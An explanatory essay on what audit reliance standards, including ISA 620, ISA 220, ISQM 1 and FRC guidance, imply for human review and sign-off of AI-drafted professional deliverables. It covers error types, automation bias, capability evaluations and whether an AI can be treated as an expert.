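# What professional reliance standards imply for human oversight of AI-drafted work

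## What are reliance standards, and what do they have to do with AI drafts?

A reliance standard is a professional rule that sets out when, and after what checks, a professional may use work done by someone or something else. Most professions need such rules because the person who signs a piece of work has seldom done all of it. A senior doctor countersigns a trainee's notes, and a law firm partner files a brief that a junior colleague researched and wrote. A deliverable is a finished piece of professional work, such as a report, memo, opinion or clinical note, that a client, court, patient or the public will use. Sign-off is the recorded act by which a named professional approves the deliverable and takes responsibility for it.

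Auditors have probably gone further than anyone else in writing these rules down, because the one person who signs an audit relies on so much work by others. The audit of a multinational company can take hundreds of people in dozens of countries, and it also draws on property valuers, actuaries and the outside companies that run the client's payroll. Language models now write first drafts of many of the same deliverables, so the signer must also decide how much of an AI draft to check before putting their name to it.

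### Audits, assurance and the bodies that write the rules

A company's managers prepare its financial statements and have obvious reasons to make them look good. An audit is an independent examination of those statements. It ends in an opinion on whether they are free of material misstatement, which means an error or falsehood large enough to influence the decisions of people who use the accounts. One member of the audit firm, the engagement partner, is responsible for the audit and its report, including the opinion. The auditor bases the opinion on information called audit evidence, such as contracts, confirmations from banks and recalculations.

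An audit gives reasonable assurance. The auditing standards define this as a high level of assurance that still falls short of a guarantee. Auditors test samples, many figures in the accounts are estimates, and a determined fraudster can forge documents, so certainty is not on offer at any price that companies would pay. The idea has a simple arithmetic form:

audit risk = risk of material misstatement × detection risk

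Audit risk here is the chance that the accounts are materially wrong and the auditor fails to notice. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's procedures miss a material misstatement. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 40% chance that a set of accounts contains a material misstatement, and wants an audit risk of no more than 5%. Detection risk can then be at most 0.05 / 0.4 = 0.125, so the procedures may miss no more than one material misstatement in eight. The standards do not set any of these numbers, and auditors mostly work with grades such as "low" and "high". But the same reasoning applies to any draft that a second person checks. The chance that an error reaches the user depends on how often the draft is wrong and how much the checker misses.

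Four bodies write most of the rules that matter here:

- The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the International Standards on Auditing, or ISAs. They have no legal force of their own, but well over a hundred countries have adopted them or base their national rules on them.
- The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of companies listed in the United States, and inspects the firms that carry them out. Congress created it in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom.
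- The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) is the British regulator. It issues its own versions of the ISAs, with additions for the UK.
- The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) writes the code of ethics that covers objectivity, competence and due care. The code reaches accountants who never audit anything, including those who give tax or consulting advice.

### The pattern that reliance standards share

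The rules differ in detail from one kind of outside work to another, but most of them ask the same things of the person who wants to use it:

1. Find out whether the source of the work is competent and objective.
2. Understand what the source did, including the methods, data and assumptions.
3. Evaluate the result, and compare it with whatever else you know.
4. Remain responsible for the deliverable.

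The clearest case is the rule on specialists, who are people or organizations with expertise outside accounting and auditing whose work an auditor uses. The international standards call such a specialist an "auditor's expert". The British version, the FRC's *ISA (UK) 620* (2025), is titled "Using the Work of an Auditor's Expert".

Suppose a company owns an office building and reports it in its accounts at $40 million. The auditor knows accounting but not what offices sell for, so the audit firm hires a property valuer. Before relying on the valuer, the auditor asks whether this person has valued offices in this city before, and whether the valuer's firm also earns letting fees from the company, which would give the valuer a reason to please the owner. The auditor also needs to understand the method. The valuer has divided the yearly rent by a yield, the annual return that buyers of such buildings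 expect: $2.4 million / 0.06 = $40 million. With a yield of 5%, the same building would be worth $48 million. The valuation depends almost entirely on the rent and the yield, so the auditor checks the rent against the signed leases and the yield against recent sales nearby. If the auditor knows from another part of the audit that the largest tenant has given notice, the rent figure needs a second look, however well qualified the valuer is.

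If the value turns out to be badly wrong, the engagement partner cannot use the valuer's estimate as an excuse. Under the ISAs, the auditor is solely responsible for the audit opinion, and using an expert does not reduce that responsibility.

These requirements serve different purposes. Checking competence and objectivity helps the auditor judge how likely the valuation is to be wrong before opening it. Understanding and evaluating the valuation is meant to find any errors in it. Responsibility gives the partner an incentive to do both properly, though it doesn't find errors itself. How well that incentive works is an empirical question.

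Auditors cannot easily inspect some of their sources. One example is a service organization, an outside company that runs a process affecting the client's accounts, such as payroll. It may serve thousands of clients and will not let each client's auditor inspect it. Instead, a second, independent auditor examines the service organization's controls and issues a control report that all the clients' auditors can use.

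### How a language model writes a draft, and how the draft goes wrong

In an AI-drafted deliverable, an AI system writes all or most of the text and a person then signs it. The system is normally a large language model, a neural network trained on a vast body of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and solve problems. The model writes a memo one small piece of text at a time, choosing each piece based on the instructions, any documents the user has supplied and what it has already written. Many products also let the model search for sources or run calculations. An agentic system carries out a long series of steps toward a goal with little instruction along the way.

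The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), written for the technical teams that develop AI tools inside audit firms, sorts deficient output from language models into five types. The types fit drafts in any profession. Here they are with examples from an imagined memo on the $40 million building.

| Type of error | Example in the valuation memo | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination (invented content) | The memo cites the sale of a neighboring building that never took place | A search of the property records |
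| Distortion (wrong meaning, emphasis or implication) | A lease allows the landlord to raise the rent, and the memo treats the rise as agreed | The lease itself |
| Faulty reasoning | The memo applies a yield from city-center offices to a building in a distant suburb | Knowledge of the property market |
| Inconsistency | The rent is $2.4 million in the text and $2.6 million in a table | A careful reading of the memo |
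| Omission (something that belongs in the deliverable is missing) | The memo never mentions that the largest tenant has given notice | The tenant's letter, if the reader knows to look for it |

The right-hand column matters most for oversight. Someone who reads only the memo can count on finding the inconsistency, and may find the faulty reasoning with enough experience of the market. They can't distinguish the invented sale and the distorted lease from true statements without opening another document. An omission is even harder to catch because the memo contains no sentence that could make the reader suspicious.

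The FRC attributes these errors to four limits of language models: they lack a true understanding of meaning, depend on their training data, can learn only a finite number of patterns, and can take in only a limited amount of text at once. The claim about understanding is disputable. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reported in the second *International AI Safety Report* that leading systems had achieved gold-medal performance on International Mathematical Olympiad questions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models only reproduce patterns without logic. Search tools also make models less dependent on their training data. But the list of errors still applies even if the FRC is wrong about their causes, because all five types can appear in a draft.

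A draft can also be wrong even when the model has made no mistake. In one of the regulator's examples, an auditor uploads last year's memo as background, but some of the facts in it have since changed. The new draft then lacks important considerations, and a reader who compares it with the memo may find that the two agree. In agentic systems, a small mistake in an early step can grow as later steps process it. The original instruction can change in meaning as the system repeatedly compresses it to save space. Information can also become distorted even when every component works as it should, in which case there is no single faulty step to find.

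Review, in which a person examines a draft before sign-off, is the safeguard against these errors reaching the user. It can mean anything from a day with the source documents to a two-minute skim. The FRC calls a person who directs, authorizes or reviews what the system does while it runs a "human in the loop". With an agentic system, that person may set the goal and then check the work only at a few chosen points.

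People who review a machine's output are known to be prone to automation bias, the tendency to favor that output even when other information suggests that it is wrong. A reviewer may have the tenant's letter on the desk and still accept the memo's rent figure, or may stop looking for problems because the system has flagged none. The FRC lists this bias among the reasons a person may make poor decisions at a control point. Language models plausibly make review harder, because their prose is as fluent when the content is wrong as when it is right. A tired junior's memo often shows signs of fatigue, which partners have long used to decide where to check more closely.

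### How good the drafts are in late 2026

No general error rate exists for AI-drafted professional work, but Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, runs one fairly direct test. It gives models tasks from its own staff's work and grades them as it would grade an employee. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the round that Epoch published in October. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and the design of research projects. Each model had a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new hire would get, and it attempted each task once, with no human help. These conditions are close to the signer's situation, in which a finished draft arrives from a process that nobody watched.

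The leading models in October, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that this means the output met 65% of the items on which Epoch would judge an employee, and that 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand the task over. A score of 65% does not necessarily mean that two-thirds of the job was done, because the models may have met the easier items. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these pieces of work if a person had submitted it.

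In one of their examples of such a failure, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then treated those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The experiment had taken place and the number was real, so a reviewer would have caught the mistake only by asking why so many runs came back empty.

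Newer models did better in November, though unevenly. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, again tested six models, and again none met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which would be a problem if someone asked them to check their own drafts.

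The 17-point gap between the two leading models is notable because they roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the group's summary measure of benchmark performance. (Fable 5.2 set a record on the index with a score of 174, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in November.) This suggests that test scores may not be enough to settle the question of a model's competence.

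These results are limited evidence because Epoch is a single employer with a small set of tasks, and none of the five areas is auditing, law or medicine. Selection also partly explains why no task passed, since evaluators tend to drop tasks that models have mastered. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the October evaluation because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

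The unevenness of AI capabilities is well documented. Bengio and colleagues call them "jagged", meaning that a system may excel at some difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026), who used the model before its public launch, still finds it jagged but writes that the jaggedness is "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations", and that this makes the gaps harder to describe. If that is right, the signer may have fewer simple errors to catch but more trouble spotting the problems that remain. Anyone with access to a database can look up an invented citation, but it takes someone who knows the subject and has thought about the particular case to notice that a memo's most important finding is buried, or that its conclusion doesn't follow from a correct number.

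A professional who signs AI-drafted work today will often receive a document that is mostly sound and reads well throughout, but is still below what the firm would accept from its own staff. Review will catch some of its errors. The share caught is the detection rate, and any error that remains after sign-off is an escaped error, which then affects the client, court or patient. What should signing such a document require of the signer, and how much of the answer can come from rules that auditors wrote with valuers and payroll companies in mind?

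## Do current audit rules treat AI as a tool, an assistant or an expert?

Current audit rules treat AI mostly as a tool. No auditing standard has a separate category for software that drafts memos, so auditors have to fit such a system into an existing category, and each category carries different duties.

Suppose an AI system had drafted the audit firm's memo on the $40 million building. If the system counts as a tool, the firm must establish that it works for this purpose before anyone uses it. If it counts as an assistant, someone must explain the task to it, follow its progress and review its work. If it counts as an expert, ISA 620, as reprinted by the IAASB (2026), requires the auditor to evaluate its "competence, capabilities and objectivity".

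| The system counts as | Before the work | After the work | Main source of the duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | The firm tests and approves it | The user decides whether the output is fit for its purpose | ISQM 1 and the IESBA Code |
| Assistant | The engagement partner sees that it gets suitable work and clear instructions | A more experienced person reviews the work | ISA 220 (Revised) |
| Expert | The auditor evaluates competence, capabilities and objectivity | The auditor evaluates the findings, methods and assumptions | ISA 620 |

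The duties that come with a tool fall largely on the firm, which can carry them out once for many audits. Auditors don't recheck every sum in a spreadsheet program that the firm has approved. The duties toward an assistant recur with each piece of work. Whether AI is treated as a tool or an assistant therefore affects who checks the memo against the lease, and perhaps whether anyone does.

The wording of the standards suggests that AI is a tool. ISA 220 (Revised), which deals with the quality of a single audit, defines the audit team as partners, staff and other individuals who perform audit procedures, which excludes software. Regulators also treat AI as a tool. The FRC's *AI in audit* (2025) covers tools that write first drafts of workpapers, the records that auditors keep of their work. *Impact of AI on Auditors* (2025), from the Australian standard setter AUASB, uses the term "AI audit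 tool".

### What the firm and the user owe when they use a tool

ISQM 1, the international standard on how an audit firm manages quality across all its work, groups software under "technological resources". The FRC explains that the British version requires a firm to obtain or develop, implement, maintain and use appropriate resources of this kind. The explanatory text suggests checking whether the data going in are complete, whether the program operates as designed, whether the output serves its purpose, and whether staff need training. A firm may also forbid the use of a program until the firm has approved it.

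These checks suit a program that always gives the same output for the same input. The IAASB's *Technology Position Catalog of Issues and Possible Actions* (2025) lists several reasons they are harder to apply to AI. Firms struggle to understand how a "black-box" system reaches its conclusions. Audit teams can now buy or build tools that the firm has never approved. Vendors withhold technical details to protect their intellectual property, which has made some smaller firms reluctant to license tools at all because they fear regulatory scrutiny. Unapproved use is probably the hardest of these problems to control with language models, since anyone with a browser can ask one to write a memo.

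For each audit, ISA 220 (Revised) makes the engagement partner responsible for determining that the team has suitable resources, including technological ones. Its explanatory text lists automation bias, along with others such as confirmation bias and overconfidence, as a bias that can weaken an auditor's professional skepticism, the habit of questioning evidence. The suggested responses include warning the team about situations where bias is likely and involving more experienced people. This text is advice on meeting the requirement to stay skeptical, and a partner does not have to show that anyone on the team avoided being swayed by a well-written draft.

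The IESBA Code comes closer to the individual memo. Since December 2024, an accountant who intends to use the output of technology has had to determine whether that use is appropriate for the intended purpose. The factors to consider include:

- the activity that the technology performs;
- how far the accountant will rely on the output;
- whether the accountant, or an expert they can consult, is able to understand, use and explain the technology;
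- whether someone has tested it for this purpose;
- past experience with it, and whether its use for this purpose is generally accepted;
- how the organization oversees its design, operation and updating;
- the controls over who uses it and how;
- whether the inputs are appropriate, including decisions that people made along the way.

Tying the judgment to a purpose is sensible, because the same model may be fit for finding recent office sales but unfit for choosing a yield. However, the factors are nearly all about the technology and its surroundings, so an accountant could work through the whole list without comparing one sentence of the memo with the lease. The list is not exhaustive, and the Code separately requires competence and due care, so that accountant could still be in breach of the Code if the memo turned out to be wrong. The board's staff returned to the subject in July 2026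 with a publication on the ethics of emerging technologies (Cohn, 2026, *IESBA reports on ethics for accountants using new tech*), but staff publications do not change the Code.

### Risks and safeguards in the British guidance

The FRC guidance of March 2026 is much more useful to someone checking a draft. It identifies three types of risk to audit quality. One is deficient output, the risk that the draft contains any of the errors described earlier. The other two can cause harm even when the draft is correct.

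Misuse of output means drawing the wrong conclusion from a sound result. In one of the regulator's examples, a tool checks whether contracts contain leases and summarizes the relevant sections. The auditor mistakes this for a summary of the whole contracts, so does not look for other obligations that belong in the accounts.

Non-compliant methodology means the firm's audit manual permits a use of the tool that falls short of the auditing standards. This can happen because new procedures are hard to compare with old ones. An auditor might traditionally examine 50 of 1,000 contracts in depth. An AI tool can read all 1,000, but its findings on each may be less conclusive, and the firm has to judge how much weight to give them.

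Using an AI tool to read every contract may be better than testing a random sample, even if the results are less conclusive. Suppose one of the 1,000 contracts contains a damaging clause. A random sample of 50 has a 5% chance of including that contract, whereas a tool that reads all 1,000 and misses 30% of such clauses has a 70% chance of flagging it. The FRC accepts similar reasoning and allows a firm to tolerate more errors from an AI tool if the expected audit risk is still lower than with the alternatives.

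Against deficient output, the guidance sets four kinds of safeguard:

1. Design. Developers can split a task into small steps, make the system cite the passage behind each statement, have one model criticize another's work, and add fixed rules that reject a table whose figures don't add up.
2. Certification, the firm's process for approving a tool for a particular use. Firms usually cannot examine the data on which a vendor trained its model, so testing the output carries more weight than it does with some other software. The tests may cover ordinary cases, unusual ones and cases aimed at known weaknesses such as overconfidence. A firm may certify the tool again after an update.
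3. Staff education and governance. The firm teaches staff when and how to use the tool, and decides how much freedom they have. It may let them write their own prompts (the instructions to the model) or restrict them to a tested library.
4. Human review and oversight. People review the finished output and, with agentic systems, also check intermediate results or authorize actions at control points.

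A firm can rely less on one safeguard when another is stronger. The FRC thinks lighter review may be appropriate if a tool does consistently well in testing and staff know how to use it. Review may need to be heavier if staff write their own prompts, because central testing is then a weaker guide to the output they will get.

The logic is sound but easy to take too far. Suppose 20 of 100 drafts contain a serious error, and reviewers catch 16 of those errors and miss 4. The developers then improve the tool until only 4 drafts in 100 contain a serious error. In theory, the firm could now stop reviewing drafts and still let through only 4 errors. If it kept reviewing and reviewers still caught 80% of errors, it could expect to miss fewer than one.

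But the 4 errors that remain are unlikely to be a random selection from the original 20. Suppose 16 of the 20 were easy to spot and 4 were hard, and reviewers used to find 15 of the easy ones and 1 of the hard ones. Testing will tend to expose the easy errors first, because human testers tend to notice the same errors that reviewers do. If the developers remove all 16 easy errors, equally careful reviewers will find 1 error in the next 100 drafts and miss 3, so their detection rate will drop from 80% to 25%. A firm that lightens review because its tool has improved should therefore measure what its reviewers catch from the improved tool, rather than rely on the figure from the old one.

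The guidance is also fairly specific about what a competent review contains. The reviewer needs enough expertise to recognize the likely errors, which for some tools means a specialist, and it helps to know the client. They should evaluate whether the output:

- suits its intended use;
- is complete and accurate;
- is consistent with itself and with what they know of the company.

Reviewers should know how the tool tends to fail and keep automation bias in mind. They may also form an independent view of some or all of the output. This could mean reading the source material behind a summary, or thinking of the risks in a set of accounts unaided and then comparing them with the AI's list.

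Forming an independent view is the part of review that addresses omissions. It also takes the most effort, and the guidance leaves it optional. How much review a draft needs is a matter of professional judgment, based on the risks that remain after the other safeguards, how well review can reduce them, and the harm an undetected error would cause.

### A worked example: summarizing board minutes

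Auditors read the minutes of a client's board meetings early in the audit to find out where the accounts might go wrong. The FRC works through a hypothetical firm that builds a tool to help. Its procedure runs as follows:

1. Software divides the minutes into passages and gives each a fixed identifier.
2. A language model summarizes each meeting separately, using a prompt that specialists wrote in advance. The prompt tells the model to follow the headings in the minutes, to include a matter when unsure of its relevance, to add nothing from outside the minutes, and to cite the identifier behind each statement.
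3. The model goes through all the minutes together and looks for themes that emerge only over the whole period.
4. The model combines these results into a final summary.
5. The auditor reads the minutes and confirms that the summary is complete and accurate. They look more closely at the cited passages wherever the summary conflicts with what they already knew or affects the assessment of risk.
6. The auditor records on the audit file that they used the tool and how its output shaped their further work and conclusions.

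A director might ask about late-paying customers in March, and the board might postpone a dividend in June and approve an emergency loan in September. Each item looks manageable alone, but together they suggest that the company is short of cash. Step 3 is meant to catch patterns like this. If the model leaves out the June decision, the citations won't reveal the omission, because they lead only to passages that the summary covers. The auditor will find it in step 5 by reading the June minutes.

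Before releasing the tool, the firm tests it on minutes from companies of different sizes and sectors and refines the prompts, but the firm doesn't require perfect accuracy. During training, it warns staff about the tool's confident tone and the errors found in testing. Anyone who wants to change a prompt can consult a central team.

Under step 5, the auditor still reads every page. The firm considered a more complex system that might have made this unnecessary, but decided that current models might not be consistent enough and that the simpler tool with a full reading was more efficient. The tool therefore saves less labor than one might expect from a summarizer, but it directs the auditor's attention and may pick up something the auditor would have missed.

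The regulator's other example requires far less human checking. A tool reads a client's sales contracts and scores each for the risk that the company has recorded revenue wrongly. Auditors then test the high-scoring contracts in detail, and nobody reviews the scores one by one. Selecting a harmless contract by mistake wastes some of the auditor's time, but a risky contract that the tool misses gets no detailed test in this procedure. Staff must stay alert for signs that the scoring has gone wrong, but most of the protection against missed contracts comes from certification and from other audit work on the same revenue.

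In both examples, the output guides further work inside the audit. An AI-drafted legal opinion or consultant's report instead goes to someone who will act on it, often with no later procedure to catch what review missed. According to the FRC, the confidence a firm needs in an output depends on how people will use it. By that reasoning, whoever signs such an opinion or report should want it checked at least as thoroughly as the output in the board-minutes example, which means going back to the sources.

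### Are the existing standards enough?

Most of the people who write and apply the current audit standards seem to think they are adequate for AI. The IAASB's *Technology Quality Management Roundtables* (2026) reports on eight meetings in late 2025 with 243 participants, including auditors, regulators and academics. Participants considered ISQM 1 and ISA 220 (Revised) a strong foundation and wanted practical guidance on applying them. They also regarded human oversight as non-negotiable, even for systems that may one day run an entire audit. This evidence is useful but not very strong, because the board was asking about its own standards and the IAASB's *Technology Quality Management Workstream* had started from the hypothesis that they would be adequate with some added support.

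The IAASB published an introduction and the first of four guides on November 11, 2026, according to its *Technology Quality Management Guide Series*. Guide 1 explains what an AI-enabled tool is, describes its life cycle, and sets out how responsibility for quality divides between the firm and the individual audit and how firms can identify the risks. The board had planned to cover only generative AI. The IAASB's *Latest On Our Projects* (2026) records that the board discussed a wider scope in September, and the published guide applies to AI-enabled tools in general.

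Guide 2, on what a firm should do before it releases a tool, should follow in January or February 2027. The board expects to publish Guide 3 in April or May. It will cover use and oversight on individual audits, the stage at which a person reviews a draft. Guide 4, on monitoring tools after release, is due in the summer. None of the guides adds a requirement.

That last point troubles the Public Interest Oversight Board (PIOB), which oversees the IAASB and the IESBA. The PIOB (2026) accepts that guidance is quicker to write and update than a standard. But guidance is not enforceable, and it does not go through the public consultation and certification required of a standard. The PIOB warns that guidance should not replace standard setting where standards are needed. It also wants the IAASB to ask regulators what their inspections have found about auditors relying too much on technology.

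The disagreement is partly about what "enough" means. It is hard to think of a failure with an AI draft that the existing principles would permit. A partner who signs a memo without reading it breaches the duty to review, regardless of what wrote it. But in less obvious cases, such as when a partner reads the AI summary closely but skips the minutes, an inspector has to argue from general duties about review and evidence, and the partner can reply that the depth of review was a matter of professional judgment. A standard could settle such cases in advance, but it would take years to write, and models may have changed a great deal by then. The IAASB is revising its evidence standard with technology in mind, and that consultation is still open.

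Similarly, the PCAOB in the United States has no separate auditing standard for AI. Its general standards on evidence, supervision and documentation apply to work that auditors do with AI. Its main recent rule change on technology concerns computer-assisted analysis of electronic data and applies to audits of fiscal years that began on or after December 15, 2025. The change covers matters such as following up items an analysis flags, but offers little guidance on memos written by an AI model.

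For other audits, CalCPA, the California accountants' society, advises members to judge AI tools under the existing literature instead of waiting for a new standard. The American Institute of CPAs, which sets the standards for audits of private companies, issued a practice aid in October. It covers both the client's use of AI and the auditor's (Bacudo, 2026, *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*).

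A narrower dispute concerns standards that seem to require a person to perform a step. ISA 230, the documentation standard, requires the audit file to show who performed the work and who reviewed it. The PCAOB's equivalent, AS 1215, refers to "the person who reviewed the work". It is unclear who performed the work when a model drafted the memo.

One view is that the employee who ran the model performed the work, just as someone who uses a spreadsheet performs the calculation. On this view, the standards need no change. A competing view is that if an agentic system planned and carried out fifty steps overnight, nobody performed the work in the ordinary sense. In that case, the audit file should record this, and the standards should explain what follows.

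Whether the junior employee who ran the model or the model itself counts as the performer can decide how many people look at the draft. Under ISQM 1, more experienced team members review the work of less experienced ones. If the junior is the performer, a second, more senior person must review the result. If the model is the performer, the junior's own reading could count as the review, and the draft could go forward after only one inexperienced person has looked at it. Treating the junior as the performer protects the client better, but it works only if the junior understands the memo well enough to answer for it as their own. The IAASB has committed to removing barriers to technology from its standards, "real or perceived", and any rewording of these rules should keep the second reviewer.

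### How far does the comparison with a junior go?

People often suggest treating an AI system like a junior member of staff. Whatever AI's formal category, the idea is appealing because auditors already have detailed rules for supervising juniors.

Under ISA 220 (Revised), the engagement partner takes responsibility for direction, supervision and review. Direction means telling team members their tasks, the aims of the work and where the risks lie. Supervision includes following progress, coaching and dealing with problems as they arise. Review means judging whether the work supports the conclusions and whether the evidence is sufficient. The partner must personally review the documentation of significant matters and judgments, and can leave much of the rest to other experienced people.

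Under the PCAOB's AS 1201, supervisors similarly tell team members the objectives of their work, direct them to raise significant issues, and review whether they did the work, achieved its objectives and reached conclusions that the results support. How much supervision a person needs depends partly on the risk of misstatement and on the person's knowledge, skill and ability.

Much of this carries over to AI. Direction corresponds to the prompt and the documents supplied with it, and poor direction causes the same problems with a tool as with a junior auditor. In one of the FRC examples, an auditor asks a tool to evaluate a company's controls one at a time and then combine the results. The auditor doesn't ask it to look for weaknesses that several controls share, so its overall assessment may be too favorable. Supervision corresponds to the control points in an agentic system.

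The duty to raise significant issues is harder to transfer to a model. Developers can instruct it to refer uncertain cases to a person, as in the contract-scoring example, but this works only when the model detects its own uncertainty.

The comparison with a junior is even weaker when it comes to errors. A manager who has seen a junior handle several difficult reconciliations can reasonably trust them with an easy one. Epoch AI's tests give little support for the same inference about language models, which can perform very differently on real work despite similar benchmark scores. This undermines the usual practice of supervising closely at first and relaxing as the person proves reliable. However, a firm can test a model on several hundred old files with known answers before using it on a live audit. This gives the firm much better information about the model's average performance than it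 has about a junior's, but doesn't tell the reviewer whether a particular memo contains errors.

Another difference is that a junior learns from review. When a manager explains why the yield was wrong, the junior will probably choose better next time. Correcting an AI draft does not normally change the underlying model. Some products keep notes between sessions, and a firm can change a shared prompt to benefit every team at once, but someone has to report the error to the people who maintain the prompt. A vendor's update can also change the model's behavior without the firm requesting it, which is why the FRC recommends controlling updates and considering fresh certification.

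A junior also wants a promotion and a license, and an auditor who invents evidence can lose a career, so a junior who cannot find the lease has good reason to admit it. An AI system has no license and cannot pay a fine, so all accountability rests on people. In Britain, an FRC statement in PQ Magazine's *New innovative FRC guidance on audit and AI* explicitly assigns it to the firms and "Responsible Individuals", the people authorized to sign audit reports. Under ordinary supervision, two people have reason to care whether the memo is right before the partner sees it, but there may be only one when an AI system drafts it.

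The volume of AI-drafted work may strain the rules most. Suppose a junior takes eight hours to write a memo and a manager takes one hour to review it. One manager can then keep up with eight juniors. If an AI system writes a comparable memo in ten minutes, it produces 48 in an eight-hour day, and reviewing them to the same standard would take 48 hours. The firm can produce fewer memos, find five more managers, or cut each review to ten minutes, and the audit file would not necessarily show that the reviews were shortened. The supervision standards do not limit how much work one person may review, probably because slow drafting used to limit it.

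A junior who misunderstands a new rule on leases affects a handful of clients, but a widely used tool that makes the same error can affect hundreds of audits. Each reviewer sees only one of those audits and may take the problem for an isolated slip. The firm's duties under ISQM 1 address this problem in a way that supervision cannot, because the firm can compare results across audits and withdraw the tool. A firm therefore has good reason both to certify a drafting system as a tool and to have someone review each draft as a junior's work. Neither certification nor review helps when the reviewer lacks the expertise to judge the memo, which is the situation the rules on specialists address.

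## Can the rules on relying on specialists be applied to an AI system?

Auditors could apply most of the tests for specialists to an AI system, with some changes. But the tests they could not apply are largely the ones that make it reasonable for a non-expert to trust an expert, so an AI system cannot simply take the specialist's place.

A manager usually has the skills to write the memo a junior submits for review, but probably not to value an office building. The rules on specialists exist to provide other grounds for accepting a valuer's answer.

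### What the rules require when the specialist is a person

The AUASB's *ASA 620 Using the Work of an Auditor's Expert* (2021), the Australian edition of ISA 620, conforms with the international text. It takes the auditor through these steps:

1. Decide whether the audit needs an expert. Experience with similar companies, or some study, may be enough instead.
2. Evaluate the expert's competence, capabilities and objectivity. Competence is the nature and level of their expertise. Capability is their ability to use it on this job, which can depend on time, location and resources. Objectivity concerns bias, conflicts of interest and the influence of other people.
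3. Understand the field well enough to define the work and judge the result.
4. Agree on the scope and aims of the work, who does what, how the expert will report, and confidentiality.
5. Evaluate whether the findings are reasonable and consistent with other evidence, whether the main assumptions and methods suit the circumstances, and whether the important source data are relevant, complete and accurate.
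6. If the work is inadequate, arrange more work by the expert or carry out other procedures.

The auditor remains solely responsible for the opinion, and a clean audit report must not mention the expert unless the law requires it. But an auditor who has followed the standard and found the expert's work adequate may accept the expert's conclusions as audit evidence.

In the United States, the PCAOB's *AS 1210* sets out a similar process for outside specialists hired by the audit firm. The auditor checks the specialist's license, experience and reputation, and must not use someone who lacks sufficient skill. The less objective the specialist is, the more the auditor must test the data, assumptions and methods. If the specialist's objectivity is low, the auditor treats the work as if it came from the client's own specialist.

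New international rules apply to audits of periods beginning on or after December 15, 2026, so for companies that report by calendar year, they will first apply to the audit of the 2027 accounts. The IAASB added a paragraph to ISA 620 that bars auditors from using experts who lack the necessary competence or capabilities, or whose objectivity is under a threat that cannot be reduced to an acceptable level. The old text only implied this. According to the IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2026), the board first planned to cover the point in explanatory text, but made it a requirement after regulators and others asked for one.

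The ethics board's rules, in the IESBA's *Revisions to the Code Addressing Using the Work of an External Expert*, are stricter. They also cover tax and consulting work, and they forbid using an expert if the accountant cannot determine whether the expert is competent and objective. For audits of listed companies and other public interest entities, the accountant must obtain written answers on 15 kinds of interest and relationship, including loans, gifts and jobs held by close family. If the expert refuses for any reason, the accountant cannot use the work, as the board's staff explain in *Using the Work of an External Expert* (2025).

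### Why an AI system falls outside the text

ISA 620 defines an auditor's expert as an "individual or organization", and the PCAOB's equivalent is "a person (or firm)". An AI system is neither a person nor an organization. The IESBA staff add that they expect an individual to be in charge of the work even when an organization does it.

The IAASB did not change its definition in January, but this is weak evidence of its view of AI. The project was meant to keep ISA 620 in line with the ethics code, and the board did not fully review the standard.

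It is hard to count the vendor as the organization, because its expertise is in developing AI systems, and nobody there has agreed to value this building or will discuss the result. The ethics rules also exclude both information that an outside source provides for general use and work that the accountant directs, supervises and reviews.

An AI system falls outside ISA 620's definition of an expert, so the standard's permission to accept an expert's conclusions does not extend to an AI draft. The auditor is still just as responsible for an opinion that rests on the draft.

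The rules apply in full when a human valuer uses AI to write the report. When an expert brings in a second expert, the IESBA staff treat the second as part of the first expert's resources, and the accountant must evaluate both. The same reasoning should extend to software. An auditor who carefully checks a valuer's license but never asks whether a model chose the yield may have evaluated the wrong source.

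### What would satisfy each test

| Test | What would satisfy it for an AI system | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Need for expertise | A decision about who can judge the technical parts of the draft | Carries over |
| Competence | Measured performance on the same kind of task | Needs a substitute |
| Capability | Access to the documents, data and tools that the job requires | Carries over |
| Objectivity | Stable answers when the prompt or the user's stated view changes, and knowledge of the vendor's interests | Needs a substitute |
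| Understanding the field | Knowledge of the subject and of how the system tends to fail | Carries over, with an addition |
| Agreed scope | A written task specification | Needs a substitute |
| Evaluating findings, assumptions, methods and data | The same checks as for a person's work | Carries over |
| License | Nothing equivalent | Fails |
| Personal liability | Nothing equivalent | Fails |
| Answers that reflect how the expert reached the result | Records of searches and calculations, which do part of the job | Fails |
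| Sole responsibility of the signer | A named person who signs | Carries over |

Auditors mostly infer a human specialist's competence from qualifications, reputation and past work. They also have to match the specialty to the job, since an actuary who is excellent on property insurance may know little about pensions. For an AI system, the firm can instead rely on the results of its tests on old cases, provided those cases closely resemble the real work. Such results are arguably better evidence than a license. The test cases should involve the same type of asset and similar documents as the real work, and the firm should test the same version of the system that it will use, with much the same instructions.

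In emerging fields, where credentials may not exist yet, the ethics rules let the accountant give weight to an expert's experience in a related field. That is sensible for people, because someone who values hotels well can probably learn to value student housing. It is much riskier for AI systems, because they perform unevenly on tasks that look alike. For the same reason, an AI system's pass in the valuers' professional exam should be treated with caution.

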